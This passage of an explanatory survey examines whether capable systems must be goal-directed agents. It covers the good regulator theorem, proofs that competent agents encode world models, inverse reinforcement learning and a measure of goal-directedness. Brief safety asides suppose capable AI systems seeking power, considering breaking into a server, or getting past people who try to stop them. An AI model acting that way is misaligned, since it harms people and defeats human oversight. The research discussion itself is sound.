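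Gillen and Barnett can restate their claim as a prediction that people can test without agreeing on what a goal is: a system that has overcome a hundred varied obstacles on the way to an outcome will probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. This avoids the objection that "well described" depends on who is describing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states.

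### Whether heuristics could be enough

A system that reliably overcomes many obstacles may or may not be working out each plan afresh, depending on how the obstacles combine. Suppose a project may involve any of 40 known obstacles, each either present or absent. There are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, far too many to memorise. But if the system can deal with each obstacle separately, it needs only 40 rules. These rules fail when the obstacles interact, for instance when removing one makes another worse, or when a new obstacle appears that none of the rules covers.

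*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an essay from March 2026, applies a similar idea to large language models (LLMs). It describes a model as an enormous collection of short computations that can use each other's outputs, and suggests that this is how models can be capable "without apparent agent structure". The evidence is mainly the author's impression that models try one strategy after another and less often use the details of what went wrong to devise a better strategy. The author concedes that long written reasoning may make the theory irrelevant, since it lets a model chain many short computations.

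Even if the description is right, it does not rule out agent structure. A commenter on the essay notes that simple logic gates can make up any program, so short computations could also make up a search. Whether they do depends on how the model connects them.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the sharper claim that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. On this theory, the rarity of a task should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. One could test this by checking whether models lose more of their skill than people do when they switch from chess to "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as sufficiently similar, because otherwise the theory could fit any result. If the theory is true, it casts doubt on whether language models can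 do highly novel research, but it doesn't contradict Gillen and Barnett's claim about any system that can.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks require this kind of agency. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth argues that consequentialism is a fairly simple and effective way of achieving goals, so anything that achieves them efficiently will tend to approximate it. Wentworth expects curing cancer, for example, to involve seeking power in ways that conflict with human values. Richard Ngo replies by applying the same argument to other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, so Ngo asks what makes curing cancer different. Ngo adds that evolution shaped people strongly for agency but poorly for many kinds of abstract thinking, so a system with much less agency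 might outperform us at some intellectual work.

Another commenter points out that chess programs do search, so they aren't an example of success without a selection criterion, though their criterion covers only positions on a board. Ngo's objection is best read as one about scope, like MacDermott's disagreement with Gillen over whether a capable research system would consider breaking into a server. How much of the world a system must take into account probably depends on how far people can isolate its task.

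### Structure outside the system

A system can also leave part of the work to its environment. The mouse with the crumbs stores most of its memory on the floor of the maze. Similarly, a laboratory could test a million compounds on cancer cells and keep whichever ones work. The laboratory must be able to recognise success, as Gillen and Barnett require, but only after each trial, and it doesn't need to predict what any compound will do. This method fails when trials are expensive or irreversible, or when there are too many options. In a maze with 30 two-way junctions, for example, a million trials would cover only about a thousandth of the routes.

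The planning may also have happened before the system existed. A programmer could discover a flaw in a widely used operating system and write a short script that takes over thousands of computers the next day. The script has no world model, but the programmer needed one to write it. Garrabrant allows for such cases by saying that the agent-like architecture can be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. A digger wasp that always responds to a stimulus with the same routine would then count as part of a larger system in which evolution did the searching.

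This makes the conjecture easier to believe but less informative about a trained network. The training algorithm is part of the network's causal history, so the conjecture could hold even if the network itself were only a lookup table. Drawing a conclusion about the network requires testing it on obstacles that its training did not prepare it for. The programmer's script fails such a test once someone repairs the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan might look for another flaw.

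A critic of Wentworth's version describes a case that lies between these two. A computer sends out simple robots to collect a resource, then each day makes more robots like the ones that collected the most. The robots don't plan, and it is hard to say where a world model would be. If the computer learns to predict how well each robot design will do and searches for a design with a good prediction, it improves faster and has an obvious world model and search process. Engineers might well choose this second system for its speed, but that does not show that every fast process must have the same structure.

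### Danger without an explicit goal

Dovetail cares about the answer partly for safety reasons. If the conjecture is mostly true, developers could bound how agentic a system is by measuring its performance. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably across many environments without being structured as agents, and Dovetail infers that these systems would be less dangerous.

A system that reliably brings about an outcome despite many kinds of obstacle may also get past people who try to stop it, whether or not it contains an explicit goal. A mouse with a thousand well-chosen rules could be as hard to keep out of the top-right corner of a maze as a mouse that plans, provided the rules cover closed doors and traps. If the barrier were unlike any that the rules cover, the planning mouse might still find a way through when the other could not. To judge the danger, one needs to know which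 obstacles a system can overcome, and an explicit goal is only one possible reason it can overcome them.

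## Proofs that capable agents encode a model of their environment

The agent structure problem remains unsolved, but researchers have proved theorems about the world model alone. These theorems differ in how successful a system must be for them to apply and in how they define a model.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems is about regulators, which are systems that respond to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match. They concluded that the living brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

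The theorem proves much less than this. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to a given situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby count the list of situations and responses as the model. Suppose a mouse may be in any of three mazes, and going right leads to the same square in all of them. "Always go right" makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as a model of the mazes, even though it reveals nothing about their layout and, unlike a world model, makes no predictions.

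The word "every" in the title is also too strong. If going up leads to that same square, a mouse that tosses a coin between right and up regulates just as well without a fixed response. The theorem excludes this mouse as "unnecessarily complex", so it covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

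Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover all of them, using a different idea of a model. Their agent has an internal state, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set $R$ of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute a belief to the agent in each internal state $x$:

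$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

In words, the agent believes that the environment is in one of the states $y$ that can accompany $x$ while regulation is going well.

For example, suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "heating" and "cooling", which raise or lower the room's temperature by one degree per step. After each step it switches to heating if the room is at 20 degrees or below, and to cooling otherwise. Any temperature from 19 to 25 is good. Heating at 19 or 20 and cooling at 21 or 22 form a set $R$ that the system never leaves. An observer can therefore say that a heating thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After a step of heating, it should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then reports more than 20, the temperature must be 21. The thermostat switches to cooling, and the observer now attributes the belief "21 or 22" to it. This belief is less precise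 than "21", but the definition allows an agent to forget things.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is currently met. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It applies both to a thermostat that regulates a room and to an animal that regulates its body temperature. In both cases, the beliefs are about the environment.

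These beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief never changes. It "believes" that the room is in a state in which the door stays open, and this remains true. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective whose beliefs change as she eliminates suspects. It also covers Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that appear to seek or avoid things because their sensors drive their motors directly. Critics of Conant and Ashby had used these vehicles as counterexamples.

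The observer also chooses where the agent ends, what counts as success and which set $R$ to use, so two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, add that results of this kind assume a successful regulator and do not explain how it came to exist. Learning what information an agent contains requires a theorem that assumes more about the agent than success at one task in one environment.

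### Causal models and distribution shift

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent that copes with distribution shifts must have a causal model, which specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. Suppose a mouse has to guess from the smell of a box whether there is cheese inside. Cheese and smell normally occur together, so the mouse can guess well from the correlation. The smell stops being informative if someone sprays cheese scent on every box, but it remains a good guide if someone instead removes the cheese and its smell from half the boxes. A mouse that responds correctly to both changes, when it knows which one has happened, must have the information that the cheese causes the smell.

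The theorem covers a large class of such changes. Each one alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, for example by fixing its value, and the changes can also occur at random with given probabilities. For almost all tasks of a certain kind, the set of best policies, one for each change, determines the full causal model of the variables that affect success. The proof works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

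For example, suppose a box contains cheese with probability 0.8. Someone then removes any cheese with probability $q$, so the chance that the box still has cheese is $0.8(1-q)$. The mouse must guess whether it does, this time without smelling it. The best guess switches from "cheese" to "no cheese" when this chance falls to 0.5, at $q = 0.375$. An observer who knows only the value of $q$ at which the guess switches can calculate the original probability as $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$.

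A second theorem covers imperfect policies. If each policy falls only slightly short of the best expected score, one can still recover an approximate causal model. The model may leave out weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with a small shortfall.

The theorem's main restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success. A guess about a box meets this condition, but a step in a maze does not, because it moves the mouse. So the theorem doesn't cover the mouse trained by Langosco and colleagues, even though moving the cheese is a distribution shift.

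### Goals made of many steps

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does allow actions to change the environment. It requires the agent to handle many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The probabilities of the next states depend only on the current state and the action, and do not change over time.

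The simplest goals are to bring about one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and they may also require a particular action. A sequence of $n$ such goals, which the agent must achieve in order, has depth $n$. A goal can also be to complete any one of several sequences, and its depth is then that of the longest sequence.

The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions accordingly. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

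$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ succeeds})$$

For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ achieves it at least 54 per cent of the time. This assumption concerns only performance, so it applies regardless of the agent's design or training.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state. If an agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ for all goals up to depth $n$, its policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of this probability with

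$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most about 0.07 if $\delta = 0.1$, and at most about 0.22 if $\delta = 0.9$. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible on goals this deep must encode a rough model. With $\delta$ still at 0.9, increasing the goal depth to 901 would lower the bound to about 0.07. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term in $1/n$.

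The bound is less informative about rare events. For $P = 0.01$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 0.015, which is larger than $P$. An agent could perform this well without any information that such an event is possible. Richens and colleagues conclude that less capable agents may need only a sparse model that leaves out rare events.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose the way up from one square of a maze is through a sticky flap, so a step up succeeds with probability 0.7. Someone who can't see this gives the mouse a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can step up first and then get through the flap at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or step left first and then get through more than $k$ times in ten. An attempt counts only if the mouse goes to the square and steps up, so it can't fail on purpose.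 Its only real choice is the first step, which shows which alternative its policy favours.

The number of successes in ten attempts follows a binomial distribution, so the best choice for each $k$ is easy to calculate:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | Best opening step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Up |
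| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Up |

The mouse's choice changes between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$. The proof of the error bound estimates the probability by dividing the first $k at which the mouse steps up by the number of attempts, which gives $7/10 = 0.7$. The published algorithm first subtracts a half from $k$, which gives 0.65. With more attempts, the two estimates are closer together and more precise. Each attempt adds two goals to the sequence, one for making the attempt and one for its result, and the opening step adds one more. Ten attempts therefore give a sequence of depth 21, and the earlier example with $n = 101$ corresponds to 50 attempts.

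An imperfect mouse may flip in the wrong place, but only if the two choices have similar enough chances of success. At $k = 7$, choosing left has a 0.38 chance of success instead of 0.62, a shortfall of about 38 per cent. A mouse with a failure rate below 0.38 must therefore flip in the same place as a perfect one. With a failure rate of 0.4, it might not flip until $k = 8$, which would make the estimate 0.8.

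Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole world model. Richens and colleagues note that their proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of either-or goals, not at all goals of depth $n$. A world model is in principle enough to plan for any goal, so competence at a few simple tasks can require all the information needed for many others.

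### A test with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, then queried them with goals of various depths. The probabilities extracted from agents with more training were closer to the true ones. At a maximum depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 after 500 steps and 0.034 after 10,000.

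Greater depth also helped at first. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and stayed there up to depth 600. The remaining error presumably came from mistakes in what the agents had learned, which deeper questions could not correct.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked because the average failure rate was low. It used only the agents' choices, although the agents planned with an explicit world model learned from their training data. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction method works on imperfect agents, but it provides no evidence that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

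### Agents that care only about the next step

Another theorem from Richens and colleagues concerns myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no limits on the probabilities in its environment. Suppose a mouse wants to get through either of two flaps at the next step, and it chooses the left one. That choice fits success rates of 0.9 on the left and 0.8 on the right as well as it fits 0.2 and 0.1, because the mouse only needs to know which flap is better. The either-or goals reveal more because they compare different numbers of successes with the same flap.

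A myopic agent might contain a world model, but its success isn't evidence that it does. The same is true of a mouse that follows learned values, because the theorem requires an agent that can take on new sequences of goals, and the mouse learned its values for one target.

Handling new goals also requires less causal knowledge than handling changed environments. Suppose the cheese and its smell always appear at the same step. A mouse can plan perfectly with a model that predicts both together, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone might interfere with one of them, for example by spraying scent. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that handling changed environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than achieving new goals does.

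### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent's choices are not random and that it can see everything relevant. Santiago Cifuentes removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. If the agent chooses at random, an observer needs to know how likely it is to choose each opening step. With $m$ attempts, and therefore a depth of $2m+1$, the error of the resulting estimate is at most

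$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With 50 attempts, $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. At $\delta = 0.4$ it is about 0.18, compared with 0.09.

The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin at every opening step always has at least half the best possible chance of success. Its choices don't depend on $k$, so they contain no information about the flap. An agent that doesn't randomise can't ignore $k$ and still have that guarantee, because when one alternative is certain and the other impossible, it must choose the certain one or fail completely.

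The same bound holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that a mouse wandering at random will eventually reach the flap as often as the goal requires, and that there is no penalty for delay. The only difficult decision is the first step, for which the mouse still needs to know how often the flap opens. The goals refer to the true states, so the mouse can succeed without noticing. If they referred only to its observations, a mouse that saw no difference between states could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the maze. The theorem proves that a mouse that doesn't know the odds could not perform well enough, but it doesn't explain how a mouse that never sees the flap could learn them.

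Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. The original theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth $n$, and the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with $n$. In an environment with two states and two actions, Cifuentes's growth formula gives about $2^{4096}$ goals of depth 3, ignoring constant factors. Limiting each goal to two alternatives reduces this to about $2^{24}$, or 17 million. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For imperfect agents, however, the proof again requires a failure rate below one half.

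These simpler goals compare an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. With the flap from before, ten failures in a row have a probability of $0.3^{10}$, or about 5.9 in a million. Thirty-three successes in a row are more likely, at 7.7 in a million, and thirty-four are less likely, at 5.4. A perfect mouse would therefore choose the successes when the goal requires 33 of them and the failures when it requires 34, which puts the flap's success rate between about 0.697 and 0.701. Even a perfect mouse would almost never achieve either run, so an agent trained by trial and error would get very little feedback on goals like these. Agents that meet the assumption may therefore be harder to find than the smaller number of goals suggests.

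### Information without an explicit model

All these extraction methods use only the agent's policy, so they would give the same result for a mouse that consults a map and for an enormous table that lists the same choices. In the table for the flap, the probability appears only as the place where the entries change from "left" to "up". No entry contains 0.7, and the table doesn't need to calculate it. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. The agent may not use this information for planning, and an observer who extracts it may be able to plan for goals that the agent can't handle.

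The estimate also describes the true environment, which may differ from the agent's beliefs about it. An agent might know its environment well but plan badly, and its choices would then reveal less than it knows. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, but this presupposes that the agent has a model.

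The theorem is relevant to an old dispute about whether intelligent systems need models. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. On this view, all intelligent behaviour can arise from continually perceiving and acting, without explicit representations. For example, a robot can look at an obstacle when it gets there instead of predicting it. Richens and colleagues reply that there is "no model-free path to general agents", because any agent that can handle enough long sequences of goals must have learned the information in a world model.

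The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Brooks rejected explicit representations, and the theorem doesn't require any. The theorem does count against the idea that a general agent could avoid learning how its environment works, but only for agents that must choose before they can try. In the flap example, the opening step comes before any attempt. If the mouse could practise first, it could push the flap fifty times, count the successes and then choose, without knowing anything about the flap beforehand. Richens and colleagues mention the risk of death as one reason an agent may not get repeated attempts. They also expect that agents will need to keep learning as they act in domains too complex to model accurately, which is closer to Brooks's approach.

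### The goal comes from outside

None of the theorems shows what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows how the task scores each outcome. In the 2025 theorem and its extensions, the observer chooses the goals, and the extraction procedure depends on the agent pursuing them competently. If a mouse had its own preference for stepping up, it might choose "up" at $k = 4$, and an observer who took this as an attempt at the goal would underestimate how often the flap opens. The limit on the failure rate excludes such a mouse by assumption.

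The mouse trained by Langosco and colleagues doesn't take a goal as an input, so nobody can offer it the two alternatives. One could build a version that accepts goals and use the procedure to extract an accurate map from it. That map would be the same whether the mouse went to the cheese or to the corner when given no goal, because a mouse that can reach either place must encode the way to both.

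## Inferring a goal from observed behaviour

The theorems about world models assume that the agent's goal is known. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes a known policy and world model, and searches for reward functions for which that policy is optimal.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the condition for finite environments in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Let $R$ list the reward in each state and let $\gamma$ be the discount per step. The matrix $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and $P_a$ contains the same probabilities for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. With $I$ as the identity matrix, the values of the states under the policy are $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action, in any state, leads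 on average to more valuable states:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

For example, suppose a corridor has three squares and the mouse always steps right, pushing against the wall once it reaches the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards $r_L$, $r_M$ and $r_R$ for the left, middle and right squares, the condition reduces to

$$r_M \le r_R, \qquad r_L \le 0.1\,r_M + 0.9\,r_R$$

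A reward of 1 on the right and 0 elsewhere satisfies both inequalities, so the mouse may be seeking cheese at the right-hand end. A reward of $-1$ on the left and 0 elsewhere also satisfies them, so the mouse may instead be avoiding a trap at the left-hand end.

A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal in every environment, because all actions are then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added preferences among the rewards that explain the observed behaviour. They favoured rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and small rewards over large ones.

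The condition also assumes that the mouse never makes a mistake. Suppose the mouse in the corridor steps left from the middle square once. For that step to be optimal as well, the left and right squares must have the same value. The mouse's other steps require the middle to be worth at least as much as the left, and the right at least as much as the middle, so all three values must be equal. This is possible only if every square has the same reward, so a single mistake rules out every reward that would tell us something about the mouse's goal.

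### Allowing for mistakes

The usual remedy is the noisy-rational model, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for an agent with goal $g$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

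Suppose someone has moved the cheese to the bottom left of the maze, and an observer wants to know whether the mouse is after the cheese or the top-right corner. At each of three junctions, turning right is worth 1 more than turning left if the goal is the corner, and 1 less if the goal is the cheese. With $\beta = 2$, a mouse that wants the corner turns right with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$, and a mouse that wants the cheese does so with probability 0.12. Each right turn multiplies the odds in favour of the corner by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Three right turns multiply them by $e^6 \approx 403$, so an observer who began with even odds now thinks the corner is about 400 times as likely as the cheese. If the mouse turns left once and right twice, the odds are still 7.4 to 1 in favour of the corner, so a single wrong turn no longer ruins the inference.

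When the cheese is in the corner, both goals give every turn the same value and therefore the same probability. Observing a turn doesn't change the odds between the two goals, so they stay even however many turns are observed.

The answer also depends on $\beta$, which the observer has to assume or estimate. If the mouse is careless and $\beta$ is really 0.5, three right turns justify odds of only $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ to 1. An observer who assumes $\beta = 2$ would be far too confident.

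One justification for the exponential form is the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that agrees with what one knows. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) applies this principle to the problem. The method describes each path by some features and finds the most random distribution over paths that has the same average features as the observed behaviour. If moves have no random effects, each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, a weighted sum of its features.

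Suppose a mouse can take three routes, two of which cross a red tile, and it crosses a red tile in 20 per cent of its runs. The method gives the clean route a probability of 0.8 and each red route 0.1, because the observer knows nothing that distinguishes the two red routes. The reward for crossing red is then $\ln(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.1$.

Bayesian inverse planning combines a model of noisy choice with a prior probability for each goal:

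$$P(g \mid a_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

If the observer had initially thought the cheese 20 times as likely as the corner to be the goal, three right turns would leave odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the corner. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed this kind of inference as a model of how people infer goals in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They compared the model's inferences with people's judgements about animated figures moving through simple mazes.

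### Mistaken and limited agents

The noisy-rational model treats errors as random, but an agent can also make the same error consistently. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on agents with imperfect reasoning and false beliefs, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. An observer who judges explanations only by how well they predict the wasp's behaviour would prefer "it wants to be in the trap" to "it wants sugar". Similarly, a weak chess player who usually loses might appear to be trying to lose.

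The essay's solution is to include the agent's limits in the explanation, such as how far ahead it can search and what it believes about the world. For example, an animal may avoid all berries because it can't distinguish sweet ones from poisonous ones. If a sweet berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one $-100$, and one plant in twenty is poisonous, an average berry is worth $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 100 = -3.1$. An observer who can tell the berries apart might wrongly conclude that the animal dislikes sweet ones. The essay penalises explanations for the complexity that such limits add, because otherwise an observer could explain any behaviour by inventing a suitable false belief.

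Even an unlikely false belief can greatly weaken an inference. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the mouse thinks the passage on the left is blocked, in which case it would turn right at all three junctions even if it wanted the cheese. Three right turns now have a probability of $0.88^3 \approx 0.68$ if the mouse wants the corner. If it wants the cheese, their probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.12^3 + 0.2 \times 0.88^3 \approx 0.14$$

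The odds fall from 400:1 to about 5:1. More turns of the same kind can't raise them above 5:1, because the false belief explains those turns just as well as the corner does. To learn more, the observer would have to find out what the mouse believes, for instance by letting it see that the passage is open.

People seem to be quite good at inferring goals and beliefs together. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 222 people played a treasure hunt in which some treasures were behind barriers. Players needed an amulet to pass a barrier, but didn't know which of several wizards had it. They could search for themselves or, at a smaller cost per step, watch a computer-controlled character that knew where the amulets were but might want a different treasure.

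The model of Ying and colleagues uses the noisy-rational rule, but evaluates each action from the state the character believes it is in. It infers the character's goal and beliefs together and predicts when watching will stop being useful. The number of steps people watched in each version of the game had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's predictions. On one map, for example, people watched for about 3 steps on average, but for 7 when the map had two more wizards. Models that left out the inference about goals and beliefs fitted poorly. These results support the method as a description of human observers, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the right goal in other systems, because the character's planning was simple and its knowledge was complete.

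### Goals that nobody has listed

The examples so far compare the goals on a short list, but a person who shows a robot how to tidy a kitchen may have any of countless goals, such as putting the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) replaces the list with short computer programs. Each takes a description of the scene and outputs goals, subgoals and constraints for a planner.

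A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, takes one to three demonstrations and proposes programs that might describe their purpose. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would be if they had that purpose. The model then uses the scores to propose improved programs.

Scoring a program requires comparing the demonstration with what the person could have done instead. A detour past the sink is evidence of a subgoal there only if a more direct route was available. The method also considers how easy each strategy is to carry out. It samples $N$ attempts at a strategy, with costs $c_j$, and calculates

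$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{-\beta c_j}\right]$$

where failed attempts contribute nothing to the sum. People are more likely to choose strategies with a low $F$. With $\beta = 1$, a strategy that succeeds at a cost of 1 in one attempt out of ten has $F \approx 3.3$. One that succeeds every time at a cost of 2 has $F = 2$, so the model expects people to prefer it even though the first has the cheapest successful attempt.

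Finally, explanations score higher for being specific. Suppose only one in a hundred low-effort ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps it upright throughout. A demonstration that keeps it upright is then about 100 times as likely if that was part of the person's goal as it is if they only wanted the mug on the coaster. The simpler explanation is still consistent with the demonstration, but it makes what happened much less likely.

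Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional puzzles and on a real robot arm, with new objects and layouts. It raised the success rate by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared with systems that planned with a vision-language model but didn't score explanations in this way. New scenes are a good test because a robot that merely copied the demonstrated movements would usually fail in them. But the method can only choose among the programs that the vision-language model proposes. The model contains a lot of information about what people tend to want, which helps when the demonstrator is human but might mislead someone observing a trained network whose criterion no person would share.

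Planners can also use goal inference. In an approach called goal recognition as planning, an observer considers a goal more likely when the observed actions fit an efficient plan for reaching it. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a planner's own unfinished plans. If four equally weighted sampled routes begin with the same steps and three reach the goal, those steps get a probability of 0.75. The planner explores the beginnings with the highest probabilities first. Rosa and colleagues report that search guides based on this idea improved some of the best existing planners.

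### Measuring whether a goal explains the behaviour at all

All these methods assume that there is a goal to find, so even for a stone rolling downhill they would return whichever goal on a given list fits best. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well the best-fitting goal predicts the behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

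Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It uses a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome, as a reward function does. For every average utility that some policy can achieve, one finds the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of models of an agent that pursues $U$, from incompetent to perfect. In the standard kind of environment, where the agent sees the current state, these are noisy-rational policies $\pi_\beta$ with different values of $\beta$. MEG is the accuracy of the best of them at predicting the observed policy $\pi$, minus the accuracy of guessing uniformly among the available actions $A$:

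$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of $-1$. A noisy-rational mouse goes to the cheese with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Choosing at random would give $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

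A mouse that always turns right gets the cheese half the time in this setting and scores 0. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of a goal when the environment varies.

Because $\beta$ can adjust, doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the score. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would make a mouse that always takes the cheese seem more goal-directed. $\beta$ can also be negative, so a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. This makes sense if the score is meant to detect any behaviour that isn't accidental, though one could add a minus sign to distinguish avoidance. The score is always 0 for outcomes that the system can't affect.

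When the utility function is unknown, one can search a class of functions for the one that scores highest. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. They measured policies that usually took the best action and otherwise moved at random. As the share of random moves rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2. The score for a utility function chosen by the search fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

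The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is probably due to how mistakes were modelled. Under a noisy-rational model, an agent rarely makes serious mistakes, but these policies slipped as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. An agent that sometimes steps off the cliff by accident therefore seems to care little about avoiding it.

A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score of the best policy for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed. When the utility function was searched for instead of set to the true reward, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want those in particular. With one goal square, the search gave 34.3,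 below the 37.8 for the true reward, which shows that it can miss the best utility function. Its result is therefore only a lower bound.

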